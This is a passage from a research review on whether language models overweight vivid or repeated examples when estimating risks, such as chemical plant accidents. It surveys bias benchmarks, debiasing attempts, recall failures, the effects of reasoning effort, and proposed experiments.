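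When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities until the researchers told them to count each source only once. They followed that rule in all 744 puzzles, and their typical error rose to about 20 percentage points because the rule discarded good evidence. The same instruction helped a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, when the reports were copies. So a model that barely changes its estimate after ten reports may also be making a mistake if those reports are independent.

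### When one report should matter

A single report can justify a larger change in a risk estimate than ten others if it reveals a cause of failure that nobody had considered. An analyst using Bayes' rule can weigh only the hypotheses they have listed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a list may be incomplete, just as doctors may not have identified every disease a patient could have. The analyst can't calculate how probable the evidence would be under a hypothesis that nobody has formulated. When a report supplies the missing hypothesis, the analyst has to add it and recalculate the estimate.

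How much the estimate should change depends on how the analyst reached it. For example, a report might show that one plant in ten has a valve that jams in cold weather, and that this causes an accident in 0.5% of plant-years at those plants. If the analyst reached the original 0.1% by adding up the known causes of accidents, the total leaves out the valve. The estimate should rise to about 0.15% for a plant that nobody has checked and to about 0.6% for a plant with the valve.

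If the 0.1% came instead from counting all accidents at all plants, it already includes accidents caused by the valve, even though nobody knew their cause. The average should stay at 0.1%, but the analyst can now estimate about 0.55% for plants with the valve and 0.05% for the rest. The estimate for an unchecked plant stays the same, but the report is useful because the analyst now knows what to check. In both cases, nine more reports about the same valve would add little, except perhaps a better figure for how often it jams.

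### The test for an error

We can tell how much weight the model gave the reports from how far its estimate moved. In the opening example, the estimate for the plant rose from 0.1% to 1%, which takes the odds of an accident from 1 to 999 to 1 to 99. The model therefore treated the ten reports as about ten times more likely to appear if the plant was going to have an accident than if it wasn't. If the search would have returned ten reports either way, and nothing in them applied to this plant, that ratio should have been 1, leaving the estimate at 0.1%.

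*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures models' updates in this way, in decibans, a logarithmic unit in which a ratio of 1 is 0 decibans and a ratio of 10 is 10. Its authors knew of no earlier work on whether language models give evidence the right weight.

Current models can often do the arithmetic when the prompt supplies all the quantities. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), models judged which urn colored chips came from, given the urns' contents, the prior and another player's report. They combined the evidence correctly to within rounding in nine of ten configurations. The analyst's prompt is harder because it omits where the reports came from. A model might reasonably guess that someone who pastes in ten accident reports has a particular reason to worry about this plant. People make similar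 inferences. Hayes and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people drew different conclusions from the same data depending on whether a helpful teacher or chance had selected it.

A fair experiment therefore tells the model how the search worked and uses reports that reveal nothing new about the plant. If the model's estimate still rises on average over many runs, the rise is an error, because the reports gave the model no reason to change its estimate. It is still an error even if the true risk happens to be 1% and the new estimate is closer to it. When retrieved documents raise a model's forecast, the rise is too large if it exceeds what the documents' contents and the way the search selected them can justify.

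## Do language models show availability effects in standard bias tests?

Older language models tend to give an outcome a higher probability after reading about one recent case of it, as the availability heuristic predicts. The evidence comes from bias batteries, which adapt many classic psychology experiments into tests for models. These increases may not be errors. The batteries that test for availability also predate current models.

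In an early study of models that write computer code, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) found that OpenAI's Codex leaned toward programs resembling frequent examples in its training data, which they compared to the availability heuristic. Suri and colleagues (2023) found that a striking anecdote influenced the answers of GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT. Newer models have long since replaced both.

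### One recent failure

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built a much larger battery of 30,000 tests for 30 biases and ran it on 20 models. They wrote a template for each bias and had GPT-4o fill in the details for 200 management decisions, five times each, which gave 1,000 tests of availability. They checked 300 of the 30,000 tests by hand and found serious flaws in three.

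In each availability test, a model reads about a situation and estimates how likely a particular outcome is. It does this twice, in separate conversations, and only one version includes a recent example of that outcome. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reuses the battery and includes an item in which a company plans to release new diagnostic equipment and another company's tool has recently failed. The model estimates how likely the project is to fail by choosing an answer from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points.

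The score compares the two answers:

score = (answer with example − answer without) / (the larger of the two)

A score of 0 means the example did not change the estimate, and a positive score means the example raised it. A program that picks answers at random scores about 0 on average.

GPT-4o scored 0.13 for availability. The average across the 20 models was positive but no higher than 0.24, which put availability 17th of the 30 biases. Anchoring, the pull of a number mentioned in the question, was much stronger, with an average of 0.39 and a score of 0.60 for GPT-4o. Models differed widely on some biases. For example, anchoring scores ranged from −0.05 for a small WizardLM model to 0.67 for Claude 3 Haiku. Malberg and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size or general ability and its overall bias.

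The effect is in the expected direction and looks modest, but the score doesn't measure how many percentage points the estimates moved. A rise from 10% to 20% scores 0.5, while a rise from 80% to 90% scores 0.11. An average of 0.13 could come from small shifts in most of the tests or large shifts in a few.

The answer scale is also too coarse for rare events. The analyst's two figures for the chemical plant, 0.1% and 1%, are both closest to the 0% answer, so the test would not detect a tenfold exaggeration.

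A positive score doesn't necessarily indicate a mistake, either. Suppose a model's estimate of 40% rests on knowledge equivalent to having seen ten projects, or Beta(4, 6) in the notation of the previous section. If the model treats the failed tool as one more project drawn at random, its estimate should rise to 5/11, or about 45%. The nearest available answer is 50%, which gives a score of 0.2. A model that updates correctly could therefore score higher than GPT-4o.

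If someone picked the example because it was a failure, the estimate shouldn't change. The printed item doesn't include how the example was chosen, and a model has no way to find out. We can't tell whether GPT-4o's 0.13 is too high without knowing what the model should have assumed about that choice.

Two more versions of each test would help. One would add a sentence about a recent success, which should lower the estimate of failure if the model uses examples as evidence. That shift could be compared with the shift after an example of failure. The other version would add a sentence that mentions another company without saying how its product did, which would work like a placebo document.

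### A story about a plane

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight biases and collected almost 2.9 million answers. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 scenarios by hand, then used a program to vary the details. Each model received 3,750 availability prompts at each randomness setting.

Their example of the bias is a person planning a trip who remembers a friend's story about a turbulent flight that ended in an emergency landing. The question is whether it is safer to fly or drive. Driving counts as the biased answer because flying is statistically safer. A model's score is the share of its answers that are not biased, so a perfect score is 1.

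Most large models did well. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.982, Qwen2.5-72B 0.980, GPT-4.1 0.963 and Llama-3.3-70B 0.940. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly lower, at 0.886 and 0.887. Very small models scored lowest, such as Gemma 3 with one billion weights (0.521) and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion (0.493). Random guessing would score 0.5 on questions with two possible answers, so these models may not have understood the task. Models resisted availability bias better than any of the other seven biases except confirmation bias.

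Knipper and colleagues also wrote every prompt at five levels of detail. The table gives the average availability score across models at each level.

| Level | What the prompt adds | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little beyond the question | 0.722 |
| 2 | Some context and a clear restatement of the task | 0.821 |
| 3 | A list of steps to work through | 0.868 |
| 4 | A description of what a good answer is like | 0.871 |
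| 5 | True background information | 0.866 |

Between levels 1 and 4, the share of biased answers fell from 27.8% to 12.9%, the largest improvement for any of the eight biases. Two-thirds of that improvement came at level 2, from context and a clearer question. The prompts at levels 3 and 4, which often asked the model to weigh each option carefully and be objective, helped less.

Level 5 is the part of this battery closest to retrieval-augmented generation. The researchers added truthful information about each scenario by hand, as if a search tool had found it, and the score didn't improve. However, they chose information that would neither strengthen nor weaken the bias, whereas a search for accident reports doesn't select for neutrality. The result suggests that neutral background facts make little difference once a prompt is detailed, but it doesn't show what effect ten accident reports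 would have.

Larger models generally gave fewer biased answers, but size explained only about 9% of the variation in availability scores. Training to reason before answering explained about 1%. The reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 0.965, against 0.952 for Qwen2.5-32B, a non-reasoning model of the same size from the same developer. These results compare different models, so they don't show how raising one model's reasoning effort affects its score.

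These scores are weaker evidence about probability estimates than Malberg and colleagues' scores, even though they cover far more answers. Knipper and colleagues judged each answer by itself and did not ask the same question without the story. A model that had always preferred driving would therefore count as biased even if the story had no influence. Conversely, a model could greatly exaggerate the chance of a crash after reading the story and still get a perfect score by answering that flying is safer.

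A program sorted the answers into biased, unbiased and unrelated, and only biased answers lowered the score. A model that gave unrelated answers therefore looked as resistant to bias as one that reasoned well. Some of the improvement from longer prompts could in principle come from unrelated answers, although the best models' high scores more likely reflect knowledge of the right answer.

That knowledge might also explain why Knipper and colleagues found an advantage for larger models and Malberg and colleagues did not. A larger model is more likely to know that flying is safer than driving, but general knowledge doesn't help it predict whether an invented company's diagnostic equipment will fail.

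### Attempts to remove the bias

If an availability effect is an error, a user might try to prevent it by telling the model to be objective. Huang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They grouped biases into four families and used an existing set of tests for each. For the family they call judgment biases, they used Malberg and colleagues' battery and added an instruction to think carefully and decide based only on the objective facts.

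The instruction backfired, lowering accuracy on the judgment tests by 4.4%. An answer counted as accurate if it matched the one the model gave without the biasing information. A similar approach worked well against the models' tendency to choose whichever option came first in a list.

The judgment tests don't show that asking for objectivity makes availability effects worse, because they mix many biases. Huang and colleagues list the availability heuristic among the biases their benchmark doesn't cover, although the failed diagnostic tool in their appendix looks like a test of it. Knipper and colleagues' small gain at levels 3 and 4 is better evidence about availability, but the prompts at those levels combined appeals to objectivity with other changes.

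Huang and colleagues also used a technique called activation steering on Llama and Qwen, the two models whose weights are public. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. The researchers ran pairs of prompts through the model, one intended to encourage a mental shortcut and the other to discourage it, and calculated the average difference in activations. They then subtracted a multiple of that difference from the model's activations while it answered test questions.

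Both prompts in the availability pair explained that vivid, recent or emotional events are easier to recall. The discouraging version added that ease of recall is an unreliable guide to frequency. The encouraging version added that such events often feel more likely "than they actually are", which also sounds like a warning, so the two prompts may have differed less than the researchers intended.

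Steering reduced biased answers in that family by 28.4%, and by 26% to 32% overall. These results call for caution, partly because the researchers searched 31 strengths and three layers for the best settings, using 100 test questions per family. Random changes to the activations also reduced bias, and the calculated ones did only 1.6% better, so much of the benefit may have come simply from disturbing the model. At the settings used for this family, Qwen's results on 25 general benchmarks fell by 10.8 percentage points, though Llama's barely changed.

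Most importantly, for this family the researchers measured whether a model's preference between two chatbot answers depended on which one it read first, which has little to do with frequency. Steering may have made the models less sensitive to order, but nobody checked whether it made their probability estimates less sensitive to vivid examples.

### Newer models and related biases

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested much newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, along with two open-weight models. The five main experiments cover anchoring, hindsight, base rates, judgments about combinations of events, and preferences for the status quo, but not availability. They can still show whether newer models make the kinds of errors people make with numbers and evidence.

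The base-rate experiment is closest to the analyst's problem. It gave models the share of cases with some condition (1%, 10% or 30%) and the accuracy of a test for it, and asked for the probability of the condition after a positive result. For example, if 1% of cases have the condition, and the test detects 90% of those and gives a false alarm in 10% of the rest, the right answer is 8.3%. People often answer much too high because they neglect the base rate. All the models were close to perfect in trial runs, so Jhang treated the later results as descriptive.

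But these prompts supplied every number needed. The analyst's prompt contains ten accident reports and no base rate, so good results on these prompts don't guarantee a good answer to the analyst's.

In the anchoring experiment, models estimated factual quantities after seeing a number that was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. Jhang measured the effect on a scale where 0 means the number had no influence and 1 means estimates moved fully with it. When the prompt attributed the number to a random generator, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were barely affected. The small open model Qwen3-8B scored 0.946. But GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could already recall many of the answers in trial runs, and a model that can recall the answer does not need to rely on an anchor. Their resistance might not extend to an accident rate that nobody has published.

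Jhang also tested for hindsight bias, people's tendency to overstate how likely an event had seemed before they learned that it happened. Jhang told the models an outcome, asked them to set it aside, and had them estimate its probability from the original situation. Surprisingly, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower probabilities than when they hadn't been told the outcome. The average difference for Gemini 3.8 Flash was about 2 percentage points at low reasoning effort and 4 at high effort.

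Jhang doesn't identify the cause, but the models may have overcorrected because the instruction made the trap obvious. If so, a model in an availability test could similarly lower its estimate after an anecdote because it recognizes the anecdote as a familiar source of error. A score of zero might then be the average of some estimates that rose and others that fell too far.

### Asking for several estimates

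Jhang mainly asked whether models do better when they give five weighted estimates, which a program then averages. Research on people gives the idea some support, since the average of a person's several guesses can be more accurate than one guess. It would also be an easy remedy for an analyst to try.

Asking for five estimates didn't reliably reduce bias. It lowered the anchoring effect in Qwen3-8B from 0.946 to 0.338, but raised it in another open model, gpt-oss-120b, from 0.039 to 0.197. Jhang also told models that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. On this test, asking for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's error by 10.7 percentage points and reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2.

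Part of the explanation may be that the five estimates aren't independent. The model generates them in a single answer, with the earlier ones in its context as it produces the later ones. If all five share the same error, averaging them won't remove it.

A follow-up with four other model configurations separated the effect of the request from the effect of averaging. The figures below are average errors in percentage points. The Bayesian problems resembled those in the base-rate experiment, and the framing problems described the same facts as either successes or failures.

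| What the prompt asked for | Bayesian problems | Framing problems |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| A worked calculation | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates without weights | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Asking the models for several estimates helped greatly with framing problems but hurt with Bayesian ones. Also asking for weights made results worse on both, evidently because the request changed the estimates the models wrote. When Jhang averaged those same estimates with equal weights, the errors changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the weighted averaging was not the cause.

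Working through the calculation gave the best results on both kinds of problem. This is hard to do for a typical availability question, because a story about a plane or a failed product doesn't include the necessary numbers. An analyst would first have to supply a base rate.

Another of Jhang's experiments shows that the answer scale can affect a model's judgment. When four models answered Bayesian problems on a scale from 0 to 13 or 0 to 15 instead of 0 to 100, their average error grew by 6.8 to 11.5 percentage points. A battery with eleven fixed answers may therefore change a model's estimates as well as round them.

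### Familiar questions and a single example

Models' training data may include discussions of these tests. The comparison between flying and driving is a common example in discussions of risk, and the letter K experiment appears in many accounts of the availability heuristic. Knipper and colleagues include an answer from Gemma 2 about whether to fly after hearing of a plane crash, which correctly describes flying as very safe and dismisses such stories as "anecdotal evidence". The answer could come from similar explanations in the training data, and the model might not do as well with an unfamiliar risk.

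Familiarity with a test can also make a model look more biased. Jhang cites an experiment by Chadimová and colleagues (2024) on a version of the Linda problem, in which people wrongly judge two facts together to be more likely than one of them alone. Models made this error less often when coded strings replaced the words that usually trigger it. The original wording may have led the models to repeat a well-known human mistake.

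New scenarios reduce this problem for a while. Malberg and colleagues generated theirs in 2024 and asked others not to train models on them, but the tests are public, and newer models may have been trained on them anyway.

A more basic limitation for studying retrieval effort is that neither battery can detect an effect of the number of examples, or show where such an effect would level off. Malberg and colleagues compare no example with one, and Knipper and colleagues' illustrations also rely on a single story.

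They also don't test ease of retrieval. Malberg and colleagues based their test on research into how quickly people recall an event, and used the recent example as a substitute for quick recall. But a model that reads about a failed tool doesn't have to recall anything.

The age of the models also matters. The newest models in Knipper and colleagues' study date from the first half of 2025, and Huang and colleagues used even older ones in a 2026 paper. Biases can disappear between generations. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski reported in 2023 that intuitive errors seen in earlier models had vanished in ChatGPT. Results on status quo bias have changed too. Malberg and colleagues' models had a strong average preference for change, while Jhang, using newer models and a different test, could not confirm an effect in either direction. An availability score for GPT-4o is therefore a poor guide to how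 GPT-6.1 Sol would behave, and the near-perfect base-rate answers of newer models don't prove that they would ignore a vivid example.

### Estimating causes of death

Researchers could also ask models how many people die each year from botulism, tornadoes, diabetes and the other causes that Lichtenstein and colleagues used in 1978. None of the four studies above reports such estimates. This test would be valuable because its prompt contains no examples, so if a model exaggerated the causes that get the most publicity, the exaggeration would have to come from its training.

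The original task would not be a fair test of language models. They were probably trained on official mortality tables, and perhaps on the 1978 paper, which includes the correct answers, so they might recall the figures instead of estimating them. Researchers could design a better test by using less familiar statistics, such as deaths from narrowly defined causes in a single region, and first checking that the model doesn't know them.

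Such a test would also have to separate the effect of publicity from the pull toward the average that comes with any uncertain guess. Researchers could do this by comparing causes with similar true death rates but very different amounts of coverage, such as tornadoes and lightning in the original study. With a model such as OLMo, they could also count how often each cause appears in its public training text.

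## What happens when a model must recall the examples itself?

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a language model estimates a higher or lower risk after listing twelve past accidents than after listing three. Such a test would adapt the experiment that Schwarz and colleagues ran on people for language models, and it would be inexpensive. The closest evidence so far comes from studies of how models fail at recall and how longer reasoning changes their estimates.

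Suppose the analyst asks the model to list accidents at chemical plants, without attaching any reports, and then to estimate the yearly chance of one. A model that lists twelve has four times as many accidents in its context as a model that lists three, so a number effect would raise its estimate. An ease-of-retrieval effect would lower the estimate, but only if the model has some internal signal that the last few accidents were hard to find.

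### What could count as difficulty in a model

A person who struggles to think of a twelfth accident may still feel that difficulty when answering the next question. A model carries over only the text in its context and the activations it computes from that text, so difficulty in recalling examples can change its final risk estimate only if it affects the text or the activations.

The trace left by recall could be a run of improbable words. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. An obscure accident at a small plant is also less probable text than a famous disaster such as Bhopal, so a model may be more likely to recall it incorrectly. The list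 of recalled examples doesn't show how probable each word was, but the model's activations may preserve some sign of it.

Models do make mistakes and repeat items when they list examples, but this may be uncommon at the lengths that people find hard. *ListQA* (2026) tested models on questions whose answers are lists of three to eight facts. Every model did better on lists of three than on longer ones, but typically by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Listing twelve accidents might therefore not be difficult for a model, and an experimenter would first have to find the length at which its lists start to go wrong.

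Longer reasoning is another plausible sign of difficulty. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that models write more reasoning on problems that people take longer to answer, even after controlling for problem length. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026), Qwen3-30B-Thinking was less accurate when its reasoning was longer, with correlations between −0.63 and −0.95 in four comparisons. The reasoning could also affect the estimate directly if it stays in the context, especially if it mentions several accidents that the model considered and rejected.

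Finally, the model might write that further examples are hard to find. This is the easiest trace to study because an experimenter can add or delete the sentence. But the sentence could be a pattern copied from human writing, with no connection to how the model produced the list.

### Knowing a word without producing it

Models sometimes fail to produce things they have learned, and they usually give a wrong answer instead of stopping. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, gave six open-weight models definitions and asked for the matching words. They counted a word as failed only if it didn't appear in any of 21 attempts. The models failed on 15% to 29% of the English words, but they could pick most of those failed words from four options.

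Given a definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times. When the researchers told it that the word began with "u", it produced "unilateralism" in all 20 samples. Across all the English failures, the models produced 61.6% of the words when given the first letter, compared with 11.2% when they simply tried again and 4.8% when given a wrong first letter.

These results may not carry over to accidents. When Xia and colleagues repeated the test with 300 facts that weren't vocabulary, the hint corrected only 2% of the failures. It is also unclear whether the hint helped the models retrieve a stored word or just narrowed their search to words that fit both the definition and the letter.

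Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, asked eight small models factual questions, such as where a person was born. When a model answered incorrectly, they checked whether the start of the right answer was detectable in its activations. A trained decoder could distinguish it from other answers of the same type in 27% to 31% of failures, compared with 10% to 15% for a decoder trained on random labels.

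In 67% to 82% of failures, the model's average state across questions already favored the wrong answer it gave over the right one. This kind of baseline preference was stronger for words that are common in text, and a model listing accidents might similarly favor much-publicized ones. But word frequency can't be the whole explanation, because removing the activation pattern associated with it fixed at most 5.4% of failures. Changing only the format of the question sometimes fixed a failure, so the accidents a model lists may also depend on how the analyst phrases the request.

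People are slower to recognize a fact when its parts also occur in many other facts. *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect* (Roberts, Moore and colleagues, 2024) looked for a similar effect on models' recall, using the probabilities they gave to words. The researchers gave models a list containing half the members of a category, such as birds, and asked whether a particular bird was on it. When the bird was not on the list, two models, Mistral and SOLAR, gave "absent" a lower probability for typical birds than for unusual ones. The pattern didn't appear for birds on the list, and four other models showed no significant effect. The experiment measured uncertainty about a list in the prompt and did not test whether that uncertainty changes an estimate of frequency.

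### Can a model tell when recall is hard?

Xia and colleagues let their models report that a word was on the tip of their tongue. The models reported this about equally often for words they could recognize and words they couldn't. The confidence they stated before trying to name a word also predicted success no better than chance. Measurements such as how much their answers varied over 20 attempts were better predictors, so some of the difficulty was detectable even though the models didn't report it.

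*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared difficulty ratings from more than 20 models with the models' own mistakes on exam questions. The comparison used AUROC, which here is the chance that a question the model got wrong has a higher difficulty rating than one it got right. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Most models scored around 0.55, and the best, GPT-5, averaged 0.67. But the study asked the models how hard the questions were for human students, and showed them the correct answers. A model could reasonably rate a question as hard for students while finding it easy itself, so the low scores are weak evidence about whether models can detect their own difficulty.

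Models do better when the question is about their own knowledge. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. They scored how well the two matched on a scale where 0 is chance and about 1 is moderate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.94, while small open models scored between 0.04 and 0.64 before extra training.

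Even a model with a moderate score often says it doesn't know an answer when it does. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied knowing an answer, it got the question right 82% of the time. So a model's remark that it can't think of any more accidents may be a poor guide to how many it could list. The remark could still lower the model's estimate, because it becomes part of the context whether or not it is accurate.

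### Wrong memories and missing ones

A model that can't recall any more accidents can stop early or fill the list with errors. Adding errors may be worse for its estimate, according to *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026). The researchers tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) on 1,300 yes-or-no questions that closed in 2023 and 2024 on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events. For each question, a model gave a probability. If it remembered the event, it also gave the outcome and some supporting details. The researchers told it not to invent any.

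The researchers then found the ten most similar past questions for each question and checked how well each model remembered them. They compared different models on the same question to control for question difficulty. The table shows how the Brier score changes when one of the ten memories goes from partly correct to another category. A positive number means a worse forecast.

| What replaces one partly correct memory | Change in Brier score |
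|---|---|
| A wrong outcome | +0.020 |
| No memory of the event | +0.007 |
| A fully correct memory | +0.001 (indistinguishable from zero) |

The models' average Brier score on the past questions was about 0.10, so three wrong memories out of ten would be associated with a substantially worse forecast. Bhaskara and colleagues conclude that reducing false memories matters more than filling in missing ones. The margins of error for wrong and missing memories overlap slightly, though, so the difference between their effects is less certain than the harm from wrong memories.

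The study also can't show that the wrong memories caused the bad forecasts. A model with poor training data on a topic could both misremember past events and misjudge new ones. Because the main analysis used questions that had closed before or around the end of the models' training data, the models may have remembered some of the outcomes they were asked to forecast. In a separate analysis of open questions, better recall of similar events was correlated with forecasts closer to the market price, which may differ from the true outcome.

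The instruction not to invent details may matter a great deal for the analyst. The models reported no memory of roughly a fifth to a third of the events. An analyst who demands exactly twelve accidents doesn't let the model report that it can't recall one, and may get invented accidents. The Brier scores don't show whether an invented accident would raise or lower the estimate, because the score gets worse whether a forecast is too high or too low.

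### Does more reasoning change the estimate?

More reasoning helps with problems that have to be worked out. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, cites results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 67.1% to 76.3% when its effort setting went from 25 to 100. Estimating how common something is depends more on what the model has learned, and extra reasoning has improved these estimates much less.

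Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked models 400 questions about health, personality and jobs, such as what share of Americans had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. They chose statistics that someone would have to calculate from raw data, so that models couldn't repeat a published figure. The table gives the median error, as a percentage of the true value, for five of the nine reasoning models.

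| Model | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.6% | 39.0% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 69.4% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.6% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.6% | 88.6% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.1% | 24.1% | 24.4% |

GPT-5.2 improved greatly between low and medium effort, but the models as a group showed no reliable trend. The models also gave 95% confidence ranges, which contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. These ranges were wider at higher effort, but they didn't contain the true value significantly more often.

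Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, found a similar lack of effect when they varied the reasoning effort of o4-mini on 178 such statistics. They also found that models tended to overestimate, whereas Hobor and colleagues found that models greatly underestimated percentages in a US health survey, with a median answer of 18% against a true median of 40.3%. Neither study reports whether more effort moved the average estimate up or down, which we would need to know to identify an availability effect.

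In one test close to risk assessment, extra reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash predict expert labels for scientific claims, using climate statements and classifications from the cancer agency IARC. The model got 66.9% of the IARC labels right with no reasoning and 62.2% with the largest reasoning budget. On the climate statements, accuracy fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, then recovered to 41.7% at the maximum, slightly above its starting point.

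Changing how a model reasons, instead of how long, can also improve its forecasts. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary forecasting agent, which searches the web and then settles on a probability, with one that must follow a fixed procedure. The second agent calculates a starting probability from a suitable statistical model where one exists, then multiplies the odds by a stated amount for each further consideration. GPT-5.4 had better Brier scores when it followed the procedure, both on Polymarket questions (0.1225 against 0.1342) and on questions from Kalshi, another prediction market (0.0870 against 0.1028). This is encouraging for the analyst, because an explicit starting probability gives later examples less room to influence the estimate unnoticed.

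Effort and recall are hard to separate. Xia and colleagues found that models recovered a larger share of missing English words, by 31 points, when asked to think step by step than when asked to try again. A model on a higher effort setting may likewise recall more accidents before it estimates a risk. Anyone comparing effort levels should count the examples in the reasoning, because the effect of recalling more examples could be mistaken for the effect of more careful thought.

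### An experiment that could settle it

The most informative test would vary both the number of accidents requested and whether the model estimating the risk also wrote the list. One copy of the model lists three or twelve accidents and then estimates the risk. A second copy sees only that list and makes its own estimate, which serves as the yoked control used in research on people. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of estimates as the list grows from three accidents to twelve.

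| Explanation | Estimate from the copy that wrote the list | Estimate from the copy that only reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Number effect | Higher | Higher |
| Difficulty during the search | Lower | Not lower |
| Weak or repeated examples | Lower | Lower |
| No effect | Unchanged | Unchanged |

More than one of these could be true at once. If the effects of the number of examples and the difficulty of recalling them canceled out in the writer, its estimate would stay the same while the reader's rose. Researchers who ran the experiment without readers would then wrongly conclude that the length of the list made no difference.

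Existing work gives some reason to expect writers and readers to differ. Models benefit from making up their own examples on reasoning tasks, and *Not the Example, but the Process* (2026) attributes this benefit to the process of creating them. Reading alone can also change judgments. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that explanations written by models shifted how plausible both people and other models rated an answer.

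However, the control works differently in a model than in a person. A person who reads someone else's list avoids the effort of producing it, but a model that reads a text computes the same activations as the model that wrote it, apart from tiny rounding differences, as long as everything earlier in the context is identical. If the second copy received the first copy's entire context, both would give each possible estimate with the same probability. Any difference in these probabilities must therefore come from text that the second copy didn't receive, such as the request for twelve accidents, the reasoning, or a remark about running out.

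The experimenter can then find the cause by restoring the missing text piece by piece. If the reader's estimate falls only after the experimenter adds the sentence about running out of examples, that sentence is responsible. The effect of improbable words is harder to isolate, because an obscure accident is improbable text for the reader too. The experimenter could describe the same accidents in more and less common wording and check whether the estimate changes. Showing readers only the first three accidents from a list of twelve would separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of the later ones' quality.

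People find it easy to recall three accidents and hard to recall twelve, but a model may not, so the experimenter should first increase the number requested until the model starts to repeat or invent accidents. The answer scale also has to be fine enough for rare events, and each version needs many runs.

The best risks to ask about would be ones whose rates are unpublished but which an experimenter could calculate from injury records, much as Renda and colleagues calculated their statistics. The true rate matters because a shift in the model's judgment wouldn't necessarily be a mistake. Listing accidents from memory gives the model no new information, but it may bring out relevant knowledge that a quick answer would have missed.

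## How do the number of examples and the length of the prompt change estimates?

When a prompt contains a random sample of records, including those without accidents, a model can estimate the accident rate by dividing the number of records with accidents by the total. Experimenters can do the same calculation, measure the model's error, and look for its cause. Older models often lose count in long lists, and some treat copies of one report as separate reports. In the few tests so far, the best current models have combined evidence almost perfectly when they could reason before answering.

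### One rate, two lists

Suppose 3% of plants have an accident each year. The analyst gives the model either 100 randomly chosen records, 3 of which show an accident, or 1,000 records, 30 of which do. The table compares three ways of answering. The ranges for the sound estimator are 95% confidence intervals, and the figures for the other two are hypothetical.

| Judge | 3 accidents in 100 records | 30 accidents in 1,000 records |
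|---|---|---|
| Sound estimator | 3% (range 0.6% to 8.5%) | 3% (range 2.0% to 4.3%) |
| Poor counter | 2%, 3% or 4% | Anywhere from 2% to 4%, but about 3% on average |
| Availability-driven judge | 5% | 15% |

With the longer list, the sound estimator becomes more certain but its estimate doesn't change. The judge that relies on availability reacts to thirty accidents instead of three and gives too little weight to the 970 records without an accident.

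A higher estimate after the longer list isn't always a mistake, though. The person in the earlier beta-binomial example, who moved from 1% to 2% after the short list, should move to 2.8% after the long one. Someone with a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), should answer 3.9% after the short list and 3.1% after the long one. An experimenter can remove this ambiguity by telling the model that the rate in earlier years was also 3%, which makes 3% the right answer for both lists.

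Nobody seems to have run this exact test, but several experiments cover parts of it.

### Losing count

Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, tested whether models can work out how common things are from examples in the prompt. The examples were combinations of letters, such as (A, C, E), with 12, 27, 36 or 54 possible combinations. There were five times as many examples as possible combinations, so between 60 and 270. In most of the experiments, the prompt gave a table of how often each combination had occurred.

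The researchers set three tasks: naming the most common combination, estimating the probability of every combination, and generating new samples with the same frequencies. Each task also had a conditional version, limited to cases that met some condition, such as having A in first place. They tested six models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-7B, a 7B DeepSeek reasoning model, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. They gave each model 100 prompts per task and assigned the frequencies to the combinations in ten different ways across the prompts.

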